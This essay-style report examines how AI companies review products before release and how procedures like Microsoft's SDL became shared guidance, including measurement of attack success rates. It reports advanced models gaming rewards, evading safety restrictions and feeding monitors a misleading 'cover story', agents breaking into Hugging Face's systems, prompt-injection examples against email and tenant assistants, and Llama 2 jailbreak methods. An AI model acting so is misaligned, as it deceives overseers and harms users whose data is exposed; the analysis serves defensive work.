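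New Mexico's attorney general is suing Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on its platforms, and documents from the case suggest that some employees had seen the danger. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents filed in the case, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but met resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group.

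Stone rejected the state's account as inaccurate and based on selected information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts*. Engadget reports that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. But if the filing is right, the staff identified the risk and someone with more authority overruled them, a failure that better testing cannot correct.

In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children talk to its AI about suicide or self-harm, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). The alerts address a different danger from the one in the earlier leaked rules.

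### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google may have reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro properly, but the public had no model card to judge by for three weeks. Google released the model as a preview in late March 2025, calling it its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had signed several pledges to publish such information. For example, it agreed at the White House in 2023 to report the safety tests and significant limitations of every major new model more powerful than existing ones.

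Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It then published a six-page model card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments.

A longer report followed in late June. According to that report, reprinted in the bilingual *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), the model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels. This supports Google's claim that the release was safe, at least by the company's own measures. Google's failure was publishing the model card late, and there is no evidence that the delay harmed anyone.

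Without the results in front of them, outside experts still had less chance of noticing anything Google's testers might have overlooked. People were already using the model while those experts waited.

Much of the dispute was about the word "preview". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the full technical report would come only after the model family became generally available. But anyone could already use the preview, so a harmful answer from it could do as much harm as one given after the full release. Delaying the report would make sense for a small trial that might still change the product.

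In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they asked the company to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, and to publish its safety results on a fixed schedule. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered direct questions about whether the institute had tested the model.

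Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. Under such pressure, a report is easy to postpone because the product works without it.

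### When a review changes a product

Companies have described several cases in which a review led to a change or a delay. Microsoft's reviewers required a radiologist to approve every AI-written summary before it entered a patient's record, and its child safety tests led to a stricter image filter. More recently, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training of a new model so that it could improve security. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports the remark but does not give the model's name or the length of the delay.

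All of these accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. There is less independent evidence. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said a Google guidebook for designers had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is evidence that guidance can help people notice problems, but it does not show how many products changed as a result.

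Successful reviews are hard to see partly because they leave little evidence. If a team drops a dangerous feature at the planning stage, there is no product for a journalist to test and no victim to complain. The company may also have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing the fault could help attackers or reveal its plans to competitors.

Internal documents usually become public through leaks or lawsuits, which tend to expose failures. Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept its chatbot rules confidential, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how AI systems are supposed to behave.

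A count of public failures is a poor measure of how good a company's reviewers are. Suppose one company develops 100 products with serious faults and its reviewers catch 95 of them, while another develops ten and its reviewers catch five. Both companies release five faulty products and look the same from outside, even though the first company's reviewers caught 95 per cent of the faulty products and the second's caught only half. To tell the companies apart, an outsider would need to know how many faulty products the reviewers caught, which companies rarely publish.

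### Staff worries about unreleased models

Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models that many of their employees no longer believe the companies can safely release. She based her report on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of these people think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

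The problems that concern the employees could also make a review unreliable. More capable models are better at earning their training rewards by cheating, for instance by getting around a safety restriction. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and according to Mills's sources, some have given monitors a misleading "cover story". A reviewer who relies on a model's written reasoning could approve the model on false evidence.

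Some employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Mills's sources are a small part of the two companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The report does not establish how common their view is. But the sources know about models that outsiders cannot examine, and their concerns are consistent with what the companies have said publicly about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI.

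The models in the report have not been released, which could count in favor of internal review because it protects the public from people who might misuse them. But the companies continue to use such models themselves, and as Anthropic's spokesperson put it, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were running on unreleased models.

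### Measuring the effect on harm

There is fairly good evidence that internal reviews find problems. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, and if the New Mexico filing is accurate, Meta's safety staff warned about its chatbots. There is much less evidence on how often such warnings change a release, and hardly any on how much harm they prevent.

An experiment could help, but it would have to be large. Suppose that 2 per cent of ordinary releases lead to a serious incident, and that a more thorough review would halve this to 1 per cent. A company could choose at random which releases get the thorough review and then compare the two groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, it would need about this many releases in each group:

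7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The figure 7.84 follows from the choice of 80 and 5 per cent. The two groups together would need about 4,600 releases, which is nearly two years of Microsoft's generative AI cases. Few other companies have enough products to try this. The method would also not work for catastrophes, which are too rare to count. Nobody should give a dangerous product a weaker review for an experiment.

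It is easier to measure how many faults reviewers miss. A company could have two teams examine the same product independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including ten that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the faults that the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. If so, the product has about 30 faults (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams have found 25 different faults, so they have missed about five.

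This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. For example, two teams using the same standard tests at OpenAI would both have missed the sycophancy, and their close agreement would have made the review look almost complete. The second team should therefore use different methods and ideally include people who do not share the first team's assumptions about what can go wrong.

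## How have company procedures been turned into shared guidance?

Much of the guidance on secure AI development derives from a procedure that Microsoft wrote for ordinary software in the early 2000s. The industry group SAFECode turned such procedures into general advice, and NIST drew on that advice for a national framework. At each step, more organisations could use the result, but they also had to make more of the decisions themselves.

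### From Microsoft's rules to a national framework

In 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to make their products as reliable and secure as electricity or the telephone, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Several product teams then held "security pushes", short periods of intensive training, code review and testing. These disrupted the teams' schedules because much of the software was nearly finished. Microsoft therefore spread the work across all of development and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

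*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process for developing secure software. A product team first got an adviser, called a "security buddy", from the central security team. While designing the software, the product team listed what each component had to protect, how an attacker might reach it, and what would stop them. Programmers followed coding standards, ran tools that search code for common mistakes, and used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Once the software was ready for trial users, the team reviewed the code again, including parts left over from earlier versions.

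The central team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. They interviewed the product team and rechecked bugs it had dismissed as harmless. For a major version, they also tried to break into the software. If they found many flaws, the product team was supposed to fix each one and work out why its earlier checks had missed them.

Microsoft has required the SDL since 2004, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The requirement applied to software that handled personal or sensitive data, that organisations used, or that connected to a network. Microsoft exempted stand-alone programs, such as its Magic School Bus games, if they did not weaken the security of the computer they ran on.

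Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system built with most of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), had fewer serious security problems in its first year than Windows 2000. Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its web server in two years. But Lipner and Howard considered it too early for firm conclusions, because the numbers were small and the periods short. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the SDL from that of other changes between the two versions.

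Microsoft published the SDL in 2008 and let other developers reuse some of the documents for non-commercial purposes. By then it had also begun exchanging information with other companies. A group of technology firms had founded SAFECode as a nonprofit in October 2007, according to SAFECode's *Our History*. Members discuss their methods under non-disclosure agreements, because security information is sensitive, and then publish the resulting advice. SAFECode does not consider itself a standards body.

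SAFECode's first guide was *Fundamental Practices for Secure Software Development* (Bitz, Cochran and colleagues, 2008). Its 16 contributors came from six companies, and four of them, including Lipner and Howard, worked at Microsoft. Lipner now leads SAFECode. In *SAFECode releases "Fundamental Practices for Secure Software Development" document*, Microsoft praised the guide for describing what members did in practice, which showed that the advice was workable. It also meant that the guide reflected the experience of large technology companies.

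The third edition of SAFECode's guidance (SAFECode, 2018) added advice on third-party components and on responding to reported flaws. Skinner (2018), in *Security Tsunami! SDL Fundamentals and Where to Start*, reduced that edition to five steps for beginners: find out what needs protection and protect it, use secure code and components, check that the protections work, manage problems, and keep improving. She writes that software for medical records clearly needs strong protection, but a simple text editor could probably rely on the operating system's security. SAFECode's readers have to judge for themselves which products should follow the guidance, whereas Microsoft had decided this centrally for its own rules.

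NIST used documents from SAFECode and two other software groups, BSA and OWASP, to write its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) sets out results to achieve and leaves the methods open. It consists of tasks, each with optional examples and references to older documents, including the SDL and SAFECode's guide. Terms such as "qualified person" and "sensitive data" have no fixed definition, so each organisation has to supply its own.

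| | Microsoft's SDL | SAFECode's five steps | NIST's SSDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Microsoft teams whose software meets the criteria | Nobody | Nobody, though a customer can ask for it |
| Threat modelling | Compulsory, component by component | Part of the first step, with the system's architects and a security expert | One of several acceptable ways to assess risk |
| Release decision | Follows a Final Security Review by the central team | Not one of the steps | An accountable leader, as an optional example |
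| Exceptions | Stand-alone programs outside the criteria | Left to each organisation | A procedure for granting and reviewing them, as an optional example |

Successive versions of the guidance kept threat modelling but dropped most of the release decision. An organisation can adopt the SSDF without giving anyone outside the product team the power to hold back a release. This made the framework useful to far more organisations. For example, a small firm that writes software for factory machines can apply it without a central security team, whereas Microsoft's procedure was designed for a company that had one.

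NIST's December 2025 draft of version 1.2 of the Secure Software Development Framework adds two practices. Developers should continuously improve their development process, and they should release updates in stages and be able to reverse them. The advice on updates is also useful for AI companies. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The public could comment on the draft until 30 January 2026, and in April the framework's home page still listed version 1.1 as final.

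SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security have restored some of the detail in a guide that translates NIST's SSDF into specific activities and lists the records developers should produce. Developers apparently needed help turning the SSDF's general results into daily work. According to SAFECode's *What About the Role of AI?*, the guide underlies a new ETSI standard on software security.

### Guidance from AI companies

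AI developers also began by pooling advice. In 2022 the language model companies Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that developers prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm and work with stakeholders. These are aims more than procedures, since a company could accept all of them without changing how it reviews a product.

Google went into more technical detail in its Secure AI Framework, which includes the development primer. Google explains, for example, that an attacker who alters one layer of a model's code might plant a hidden weakness that only complete retraining would remove. Much of the primer consists of such explanations and questions for developers, such as whether they can tell if someone has tampered with a data source. Google does not say which answers are good enough to proceed. Its suggestion to record test results in a signed statement is easier to check, and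 the statement means a company can later prove which tests a model went through.

Google and other companies also work together in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which plays a role similar to SAFECode's. CoSAI published a paper on the AI supply chain in September 2025 and a framework for responding to AI incidents in October. In January 2026 it added a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. The guide contains threat models and access controls for agents, so it is much closer to what a reviewer needs than the 2022 principles. It will probably go out of date sooner, though, because it depends on one technology.

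Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups, tailors its advice to the type of model and how it is released. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer chooses one of three types of model and one of four forms of release, such as publishing the weights. The developer then gets a list of baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further. The developer should go through the guidance again after a significant update.

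One of Partnership on AI's baseline practices closely resembles Microsoft's Sensitive Uses rule, with the same three criteria and the phrase "consequential impact". Partnership on AI does not say where the wording came from, so the similarity does not prove that it borrowed from Microsoft, but the practice shows what a general version of such a rule looks like.

Microsoft's reviewers can impose requirements on the product, while under the general version of the rule, a cross-disciplinary team with expertise in fields such as ethics, security and social science evaluates the model. The general version also says companies should have guidelines on when not to release a model, but it does not specify who applies them.

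The categories are also dated. Under the guidance, a developer should treat a model as "frontier", the highest type, if its released interface lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual when Google's chatbot, one of the guidance's examples, was still called Bard. Today the same rule would make an ordinary browsing assistant a frontier model.

### Guidance from governments

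The main international guidelines came from cybersecurity agencies. The UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) for providers of any AI system, including those who build on other companies' tools. Agencies from 16 other countries endorsed them, and Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir contributed, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*. The advice falls into four stages:

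- Secure design: train staff, model the threats, and consider security when choosing a model.
- Secure development: check suppliers, keep track of models and data, and document them.
- Secure deployment: control access, prepare for incidents, and test the system before release.
- Secure operation and maintenance: monitor the system and its inputs, test major updates like new versions, and share lessons with others.

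Under the 20-page guidance agreed by 18 countries, a developer should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation". This comes close to requiring an internal review, but the developer decides what is appropriate. In *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), SiliconANGLE called the guidance "the barest of outlines" but thought companies could use it to write their own security playbooks. A much more detailed text would probably have been harder for the countries to agree on.

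The guidelines became firmer as they passed into the British code of practice and then into ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223. For ordinary software, Microsoft's compulsory rules had instead become voluntary advice.

NIST chose to extend the SSDF. President Biden had asked for an AI version in an executive order in 2023, and Booth and colleagues completed it in July 2024 after a workshop with companies and researchers. Their profile, as NIST calls an adaptation of the framework to a particular use, adds six tasks:

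- monitor the computers used for development
- protect training and test data
- protect the model's weights
- check data for poisoning and other faults before using it
- record where the data came from, or that nobody knows
- include examples of attacks in training and testing

The profile also adds AI-specific advice of varying strength to many of the existing tasks. For instance, developers "should" allow only indirect access to a model's weights, but need only "consider" preventing all human access to them. They should retest a model after retraining it or adding data, and decide in advance what would make them stop using it.

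One change brings back part of Microsoft's independent review by recommending that a qualified person who took no part in the design examine it, alongside automated tools. But nobody has to repeat this design review for the finished product. The profile also leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, where many of an agent's problems would appear.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the profile as final in April 2026. NIST invites other organisations to write profiles for their own fields, but knew of none at that time. This may suggest limited interest, though a company can use the framework without publishing a profile. According to State of AI's *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security*, NIST has also issued a Cyber AI Profile, dated December 2025, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use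 AI. The final version was due in mid-2026.

### Merging many documents into one list

A company may struggle to find the guidance it needs because so much is available. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 52 guidance documents containing more than 7,700 recommendations and combined these into 258 recommendations on 34 topics.

The shorter list removed much of the repetition, but it still told companies what to achieve without explaining how. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, therefore searched for practical methods and gathered more than 1,200 sources. They organised the results around six questions:

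| Question | What the guide provides |
|---|---|
| What? | The step a company should take |
| When? | The stage, from planning to later improvement |
| Where? | The level: the whole organisation, its data, a model or a system |
| Who? | The teams most likely to do the work |
| How? | Sources that explain the method |
| Why? | The recommendation that the step serves |

This is a sensible way to make general advice usable. A security engineer can find the steps for one stage without reading 52 documents, and anyone who doubts that a step is necessary can trace it to the recommendation behind it.

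Merging documents can make a practice look better established than it is. If 30 documents recommend the same practice, many of them may have copied it from one another. NIST drew on SAFECode, and Microsoft's SDL specialists contributed to SAFECode's first guide. ETSI drew on the British code, which drew on the 2023 guidelines. A practice could therefore appear in all of these documents based only on one company's experience. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to trace it to its origin and look for evidence there.

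A merged list also tends to lose what is particular to one organisation. Crichton and colleagues name teams but try not to prescribe roles, because companies divide up their work differently. Their guide's chapter on approving systems is only two pages long, half the length of the one on testing. They describe the guide as a snapshot of current practice and acknowledge that one set of advice cannot suit every use. The next stage of their project is to adapt the guide to particular cases.

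### Asking every company the same questions

A reporting framework can make company procedures easier to compare without changing them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs one for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Companies that volunteer to take part answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers.

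Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with questions about how a company classifies risks, how it decides that a system is ready to leave development, and whether it uses outside experts. Microsoft replied that product teams usually do their own red teaming, but that its independent AI Red Team tests anything rated high-risk. The company also handles incidents involving its AI systems with the procedures it developed under its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

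The answers can show where companies use different terms for similar things. Microsoft tracks three risks in its most capable models: help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. These largely match the three areas in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from the same month, so a shared list of severe risks looks feasible.

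Shared thresholds would be harder to set. Both companies use the labels "high" and "critical", but Microsoft also uses "low" and "medium", and its report does not define any of the four levels precisely enough to show whether a model it rates "high" would also be "high" at OpenAI. Their rules for stopping are more alike. Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, much as OpenAI's framework requires for a critical model, though each company judges for itself what is sufficient.

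Asking companies the same question may also produce answers that are useless for comparison. When asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks, Microsoft answered "yes". A company that had read a single report could give the same answer. Microsoft explained its automated tests at length, however. One AI model plays a hostile user, another judges the system's responses, and the company compares the judge's ratings with those of people. But Microsoft did not say how often the ratings differ, which readers would need to know to trust the results.

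Outsiders would learn more if the OECD asked companies for numbers with a common definition, rather than asking a general question about testing. For example, it could ask how many releases a company planned in the past year and how many of those reviewers delayed for more than a week. Companies might refuse to answer, or define a "release" in a way that suits them. As long as the framework is voluntary, the OECD has to ask questions that companies are willing to answer.

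### Rewriting a company's rule

Threat modelling is a good candidate for general guidance because Microsoft's central security team considered it the most important part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), according to Lipner and Howard. In its general version, NIST asks organisations to use some form of risk modelling, such as threat modelling, to help assess security risks. This wording is broad enough that a short whiteboard meeting would arguably satisfy it.

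The table turns Microsoft's original rule into a requirement for AI agents that other companies could follow. The right-hand column is an illustration and does not come from any published standard.

| | Microsoft's rule for ordinary software | Neutral requirement for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the threats to each component and choose countermeasures | Find out how someone could turn the agent against its users or others, and limit the damage |
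| Trigger | The design phase of any product that meets the SDL's criteria | Before the agent first gets private data, material from strangers or the power to act, and whenever its model, tools or permissions change |
| Evidence | A threat model, stored in a form that software can read and update | A dated list of what needs protection, the ways in, the threats and the safeguards, with a test result for each safeguard |
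| Decision-maker | The product team makes the model, and the central security team reviews the product before release | A named person who did not build the agent and can refuse its release |
| Exceptions | Stand-alone programs that do not meet the criteria | Only in writing, with a reason, an expiry date and the name of the person who accepts the risk |

For the email assistant that summarises messages and suggests meeting times, the requirement applies as soon as the team wants to connect the model to a mailbox. The team's list would include private messages as something to protect and incoming email as a route for attacks. One threat is an email with a hidden instruction to forward confidential messages to a stranger. If the safeguard is that the assistant can draft emails but not send them, the team has to show that it tried to make the assistant send one and failed. Letting the assistant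 send routine replies later would remove that safeguard, so the named person would have to decide again.

Microsoft, Google or a much smaller company could follow this requirement without adopting anyone else's committees or software. An outsider could check most of it by looking for the list, the date, the test results and the name.

But the neutral version leaves out some of what made Microsoft's process work. Microsoft's advisers stayed with a product from the first plans to its release, and they belonged to a team that had seen many other products fail. The neutral version requires a reviewer who did not build the agent, which is easy to check. It has no requirement for experience because companies would disagree about what counts, so a company could comply by appointing someone who knows nothing about prompt injection.

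Turning company procedures into shared guidance also loses detail about the threats. Microsoft's current method for agents names specific attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. If a shared requirement leaves out such examples, a team may overlook an attack that specialists already know about. But including them would mean updating the requirement regularly, and some teams would look only for the listed attacks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the requirement general and publish the known threats in a separate document that experts can revise often.

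Microsoft also used its threat models to guide later work, with programmers taking extra care over code that blocked serious threats and testers concentrating on the same code. Lipner and Howard warn that threat modelling would achieve nothing if the team did not act on the results. Asking for a test of each safeguard preserves part of this link between threat modelling and later work, but a company could still write the list after finishing the agent, just to have something to show the reviewer.

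Finally, the neutral requirement has no track record. Microsoft's early results came from the whole SDL, including its training, tools and central team, and concerned ordinary software. The people who ran the programme ranked threat modelling highly, but this was their opinion, and no experiment had isolated its effect. A standards body should therefore try a version for AI agents at several companies before adopting it, and count the serious flaws it finds that the companies' existing reviews had missed.

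## Why is one company's procedure hard to apply across an industry?

A review procedure depends on people and knowledge that other companies may not have. Microsoft's reviewers can draw on a central red team and experience from thousands of earlier cases. A company with ten employees has nothing comparable, and it often builds its product on a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

A ten-person company might sell housing associations a tool that answers tenants' questions. The tool uses a large developer's model and can look up rent accounts, so a tenant might hide an instruction in a message to make the tool reveal a neighbour's debts. The engineer who built the tool will probably also test it, and the founder who approves the release may need the sale to pay next month's salaries.

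Exempting small companies from review would be a poor solution, because the tenant suffers the same harm whatever the company's size. It makes more sense to work out which checks a small company can do itself and which its suppliers have to do for it.

### Dividing the duties

The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists security measures, called controls, and the organisations responsible for each. Its publisher, the Cloud Security Alliance, is an industry body that issues security guidance for cloud computing. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 controls in 18 areas. Thirteen of the controls concern the security of the model itself.

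| Role in the matrix | In the housing example | Some of its duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer that trained the model | Make the model resistant to attack, test it and document it |
| Orchestrated service provider | The platform that connects the model to other software | Check that nobody has altered the model, and plan for its failure |
| Application provider | The ten-person company | Analyse attacks on the model, scan its files and monitor its performance |
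| AI customer | The housing association | Ask for evidence that the model is intact, and agree on levels of service |
| Cloud service provider | The owner of the data centre | Help to secure the computers used for training |

One company can have several roles. Microsoft, for example, trains models, runs a platform for them, sells applications and uses other companies' AI.

The division mostly depends on who has the access each control requires. Training a model to resist attacks requires access to its weights, so the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) mark that control "Not Applicable". In the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, ten of the 13 model controls do not apply. The housing association could not carry out those ten itself, but it should still ask its supplier for verifiable evidence that the model is intact.

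This works fairly well for the hidden instruction. The developer trains the model to ignore such instructions, though the training will sometimes fail. The ten-person company can then limit the tool to the account of the tenant who is writing, which does not require a red team. The housing association can decide whether the tool needs access to rent accounts at all.

The AI Controls Matrix takes less account of company size, and its guidelines for application providers are the same for Microsoft as for a company of ten. They recommend oversight committees, approval by legal and compliance staff, and at least one independent assessment a year. The accompanying questionnaire has 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). If each took 15 minutes to answer properly, one employee would need 80 hours, or two working weeks.

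A small company could save much of that time if its suppliers passed on their own evidence. In the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the alliance recommends that developers give application companies a "Model Security Manifest", which describes the developers' security controls and how they check their suppliers. Developers should also state which duties remain with the customer, such as monitoring how people use the model.

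The alliance expects application companies to write some of their security requirements into contracts with model developers. A large bank may be able to do that, but a ten-person company usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. An industry standard could help by requiring every developer to publish the same basic evidence. Small companies could also share an independent tester, who would gain some of a central team's experience by seeing many products fail.

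Companies can rely on their suppliers only to a point, because a sound model can still be part of a badly configured product. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* therefore tell auditors to check that customers do not depend solely on their providers' audits.

Industry bodies also divide the work differently. CoSAI (2026) lists data providers and the companies that serve models to users as separate roles, while the Cloud Security Alliance treats data providers as suppliers that the model developer must check. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* calls the model supply chain "a consistent blind spot" of earlier schemes. Microsoft divides responsibilities according to whether the customer buys a finished application, a platform or only computing infrastructure.

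Two companies that follow different schemes may each assume the other has tested something. Responsibility is often scattered even within one company, as Deng and colleagues found, and a supply chain adds more points where it can be lost. The simplest remedy is for the contract to name the company responsible for each important control.

### What openly released weights change

The ten-person company takes on more work if it downloads a model whose developer has published the weights. It then runs the model on its own or rented computers, where the developer can't filter requests or replace a faulty version. In return, nobody else can change the model without the company's knowledge and make its test results out of date.

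The Cloud Security Alliance has a control for this situation. Under it, the application company should look for threats specific to open models, check where the model came from, test it with automated attacks, and examine it in an isolated environment. The housing association should decide how much risk from open models it will accept. The control is "Not Applicable" to the model's developer.

Developers still have duties under other controls, such as documenting the model and signing its files so that users can detect tampering. But this control does not cover the decision whether to publish the weights. Only the developer can make that decision, and the developer cannot reverse it.

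The matrix is also inconsistent about who should make an open model more resistant to attack. It exempts application companies because they lack the weights, but a company that has downloaded an open model has them. The alliance even lists retraining as a possible remedy for faults in such models. A later version of the matrix should cover this case, though few ten-person companies could retrain a model well.

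A company that checks an open model also needs information from its developer, and often can't get it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models and their practices. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on. Of the five developers that had published their models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs scored well, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 out of 100. Of the five points available for information on risks, Alibaba earned none, and DeepSeek and Meta earned one each.

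A fair rule would require a developer that publishes a model's weights to publish its safety tests too, including those run without external filters, and to warn users about faults it discovers later. Whoever runs the model would be responsible for filtering and monitoring. If the developer does not provide the tests, the ten-person company should choose another model or not give this one access to rent accounts.

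### Terms and thresholds that do not match

A company that complies with one framework may still have a lot of work to do to comply with another. The Cloud Security Alliance compared its 247 controls with five other frameworks. It found a complete match for 85 per cent of the controls in BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services, and for 59 per cent in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The figure was 20 per cent for the EU's AI Act and 7 per cent for NIST's AI risk framework and its supplement on generative AI.

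Bregkou points out that NIST's framework covers risk management and deliberately leaves matters such as the physical security of data centres to other documents. These figures therefore do not mean that NIST disagrees with most of the matrix. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, has no equivalent for 104 of the alliance's controls, but it leaves 97 of those to existing security standards. The alliance also judged the matches itself, and it has an interest in showing that its matrix covers more than the alternatives.

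Such comparisons save companies from proving the same thing several times, but they cannot make two thresholds equal. For open models, the alliance recommends tests against "predefined risk thresholds aligned with the organization's risk appetite". A reckless company can set a lenient threshold in advance and pass. A common standard needs a minimum that applies regardless of how much risk a company is willing to take, at least where the harm would affect other people.

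### How many attempts make a test

Even a common threshold does not help much if companies measure different things. Suppose an attack works 1 per cent of the time per attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Suppose two companies test the same system with an attack that works on about 1 per cent of attempts. The first company tries the attack once on each harmful request and reports a success rate of about 1 per cent. The second tries it up to 100 times on each request, counts the request as a success if any attempt works, and reports about 63 per cent. Both figures can be accurate. If a standard set the limit at 5 per cent without specifying the number of attempts, the system would pass at the first company and fail at the second.

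In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all from Microsoft, found this problem in published research on the attack success rate, the usual measure in red teaming. They compare the mistake to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one. The new treatment may look better only because its patients were followed for less time.

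One of their examples comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting a Llama 2 model to answer harmful requests. Adding a specially constructed string of characters to the request succeeded 31 per cent of the time, while repeating the request under different settings succeeded 89 per cent of the time. But the first method got one answer per request, and the second got 392 and kept the most promising one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 98 per cent of cases.

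Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with the temperature, so most of the apparent advantage came from trying repeatedly.

Suppose testers have ten harmful requests. At a low temperature, the model always answers two and never answers the other eight. At a high temperature, it answers each request 20 per cent of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is 20 per cent at both temperatures. After 49 attempts at each request, however, testers will have answers to only two requests at the low temperature, but almost certainly to all ten at the high temperature.

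The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask a chatbot hundreds of times, so the best of many attempts is a realistic measure. A hidden instruction on a web page may get only one chance with each visitor, though the attacker can reach many visitors. A standard could require companies to report the attack success rate for one attempt and for 100, under stated settings. Companies should also keep the result of every attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is usually impossible to correct a bad comparison afterwards without such records.

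### Harmless questions and unreliable judges

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to break the rules of large AI companies, and found that models answered between 31 and 52 per cent of them without any special attack. But some of the prompts did not clearly break those rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were plainly allowed.

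A model that answers harmless questions does badly on such a test, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. People who know the policy should therefore check every prompt before a test becomes part of a standard. They will disagree about some prompts, and it is better to settle those disagreements before any company's result depends on them.

The grading can be wrong too, because the AI models that act as judges make mistakes. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, T the share of harmful answers that the judge flags correctly, and F the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that the company can expect to report is:

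T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time. The judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's answers, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. As a result, one system appears to fail 46 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Their figures imply the following results for 1,000 answers:

| | System A | System B |
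|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 380 | 450 |
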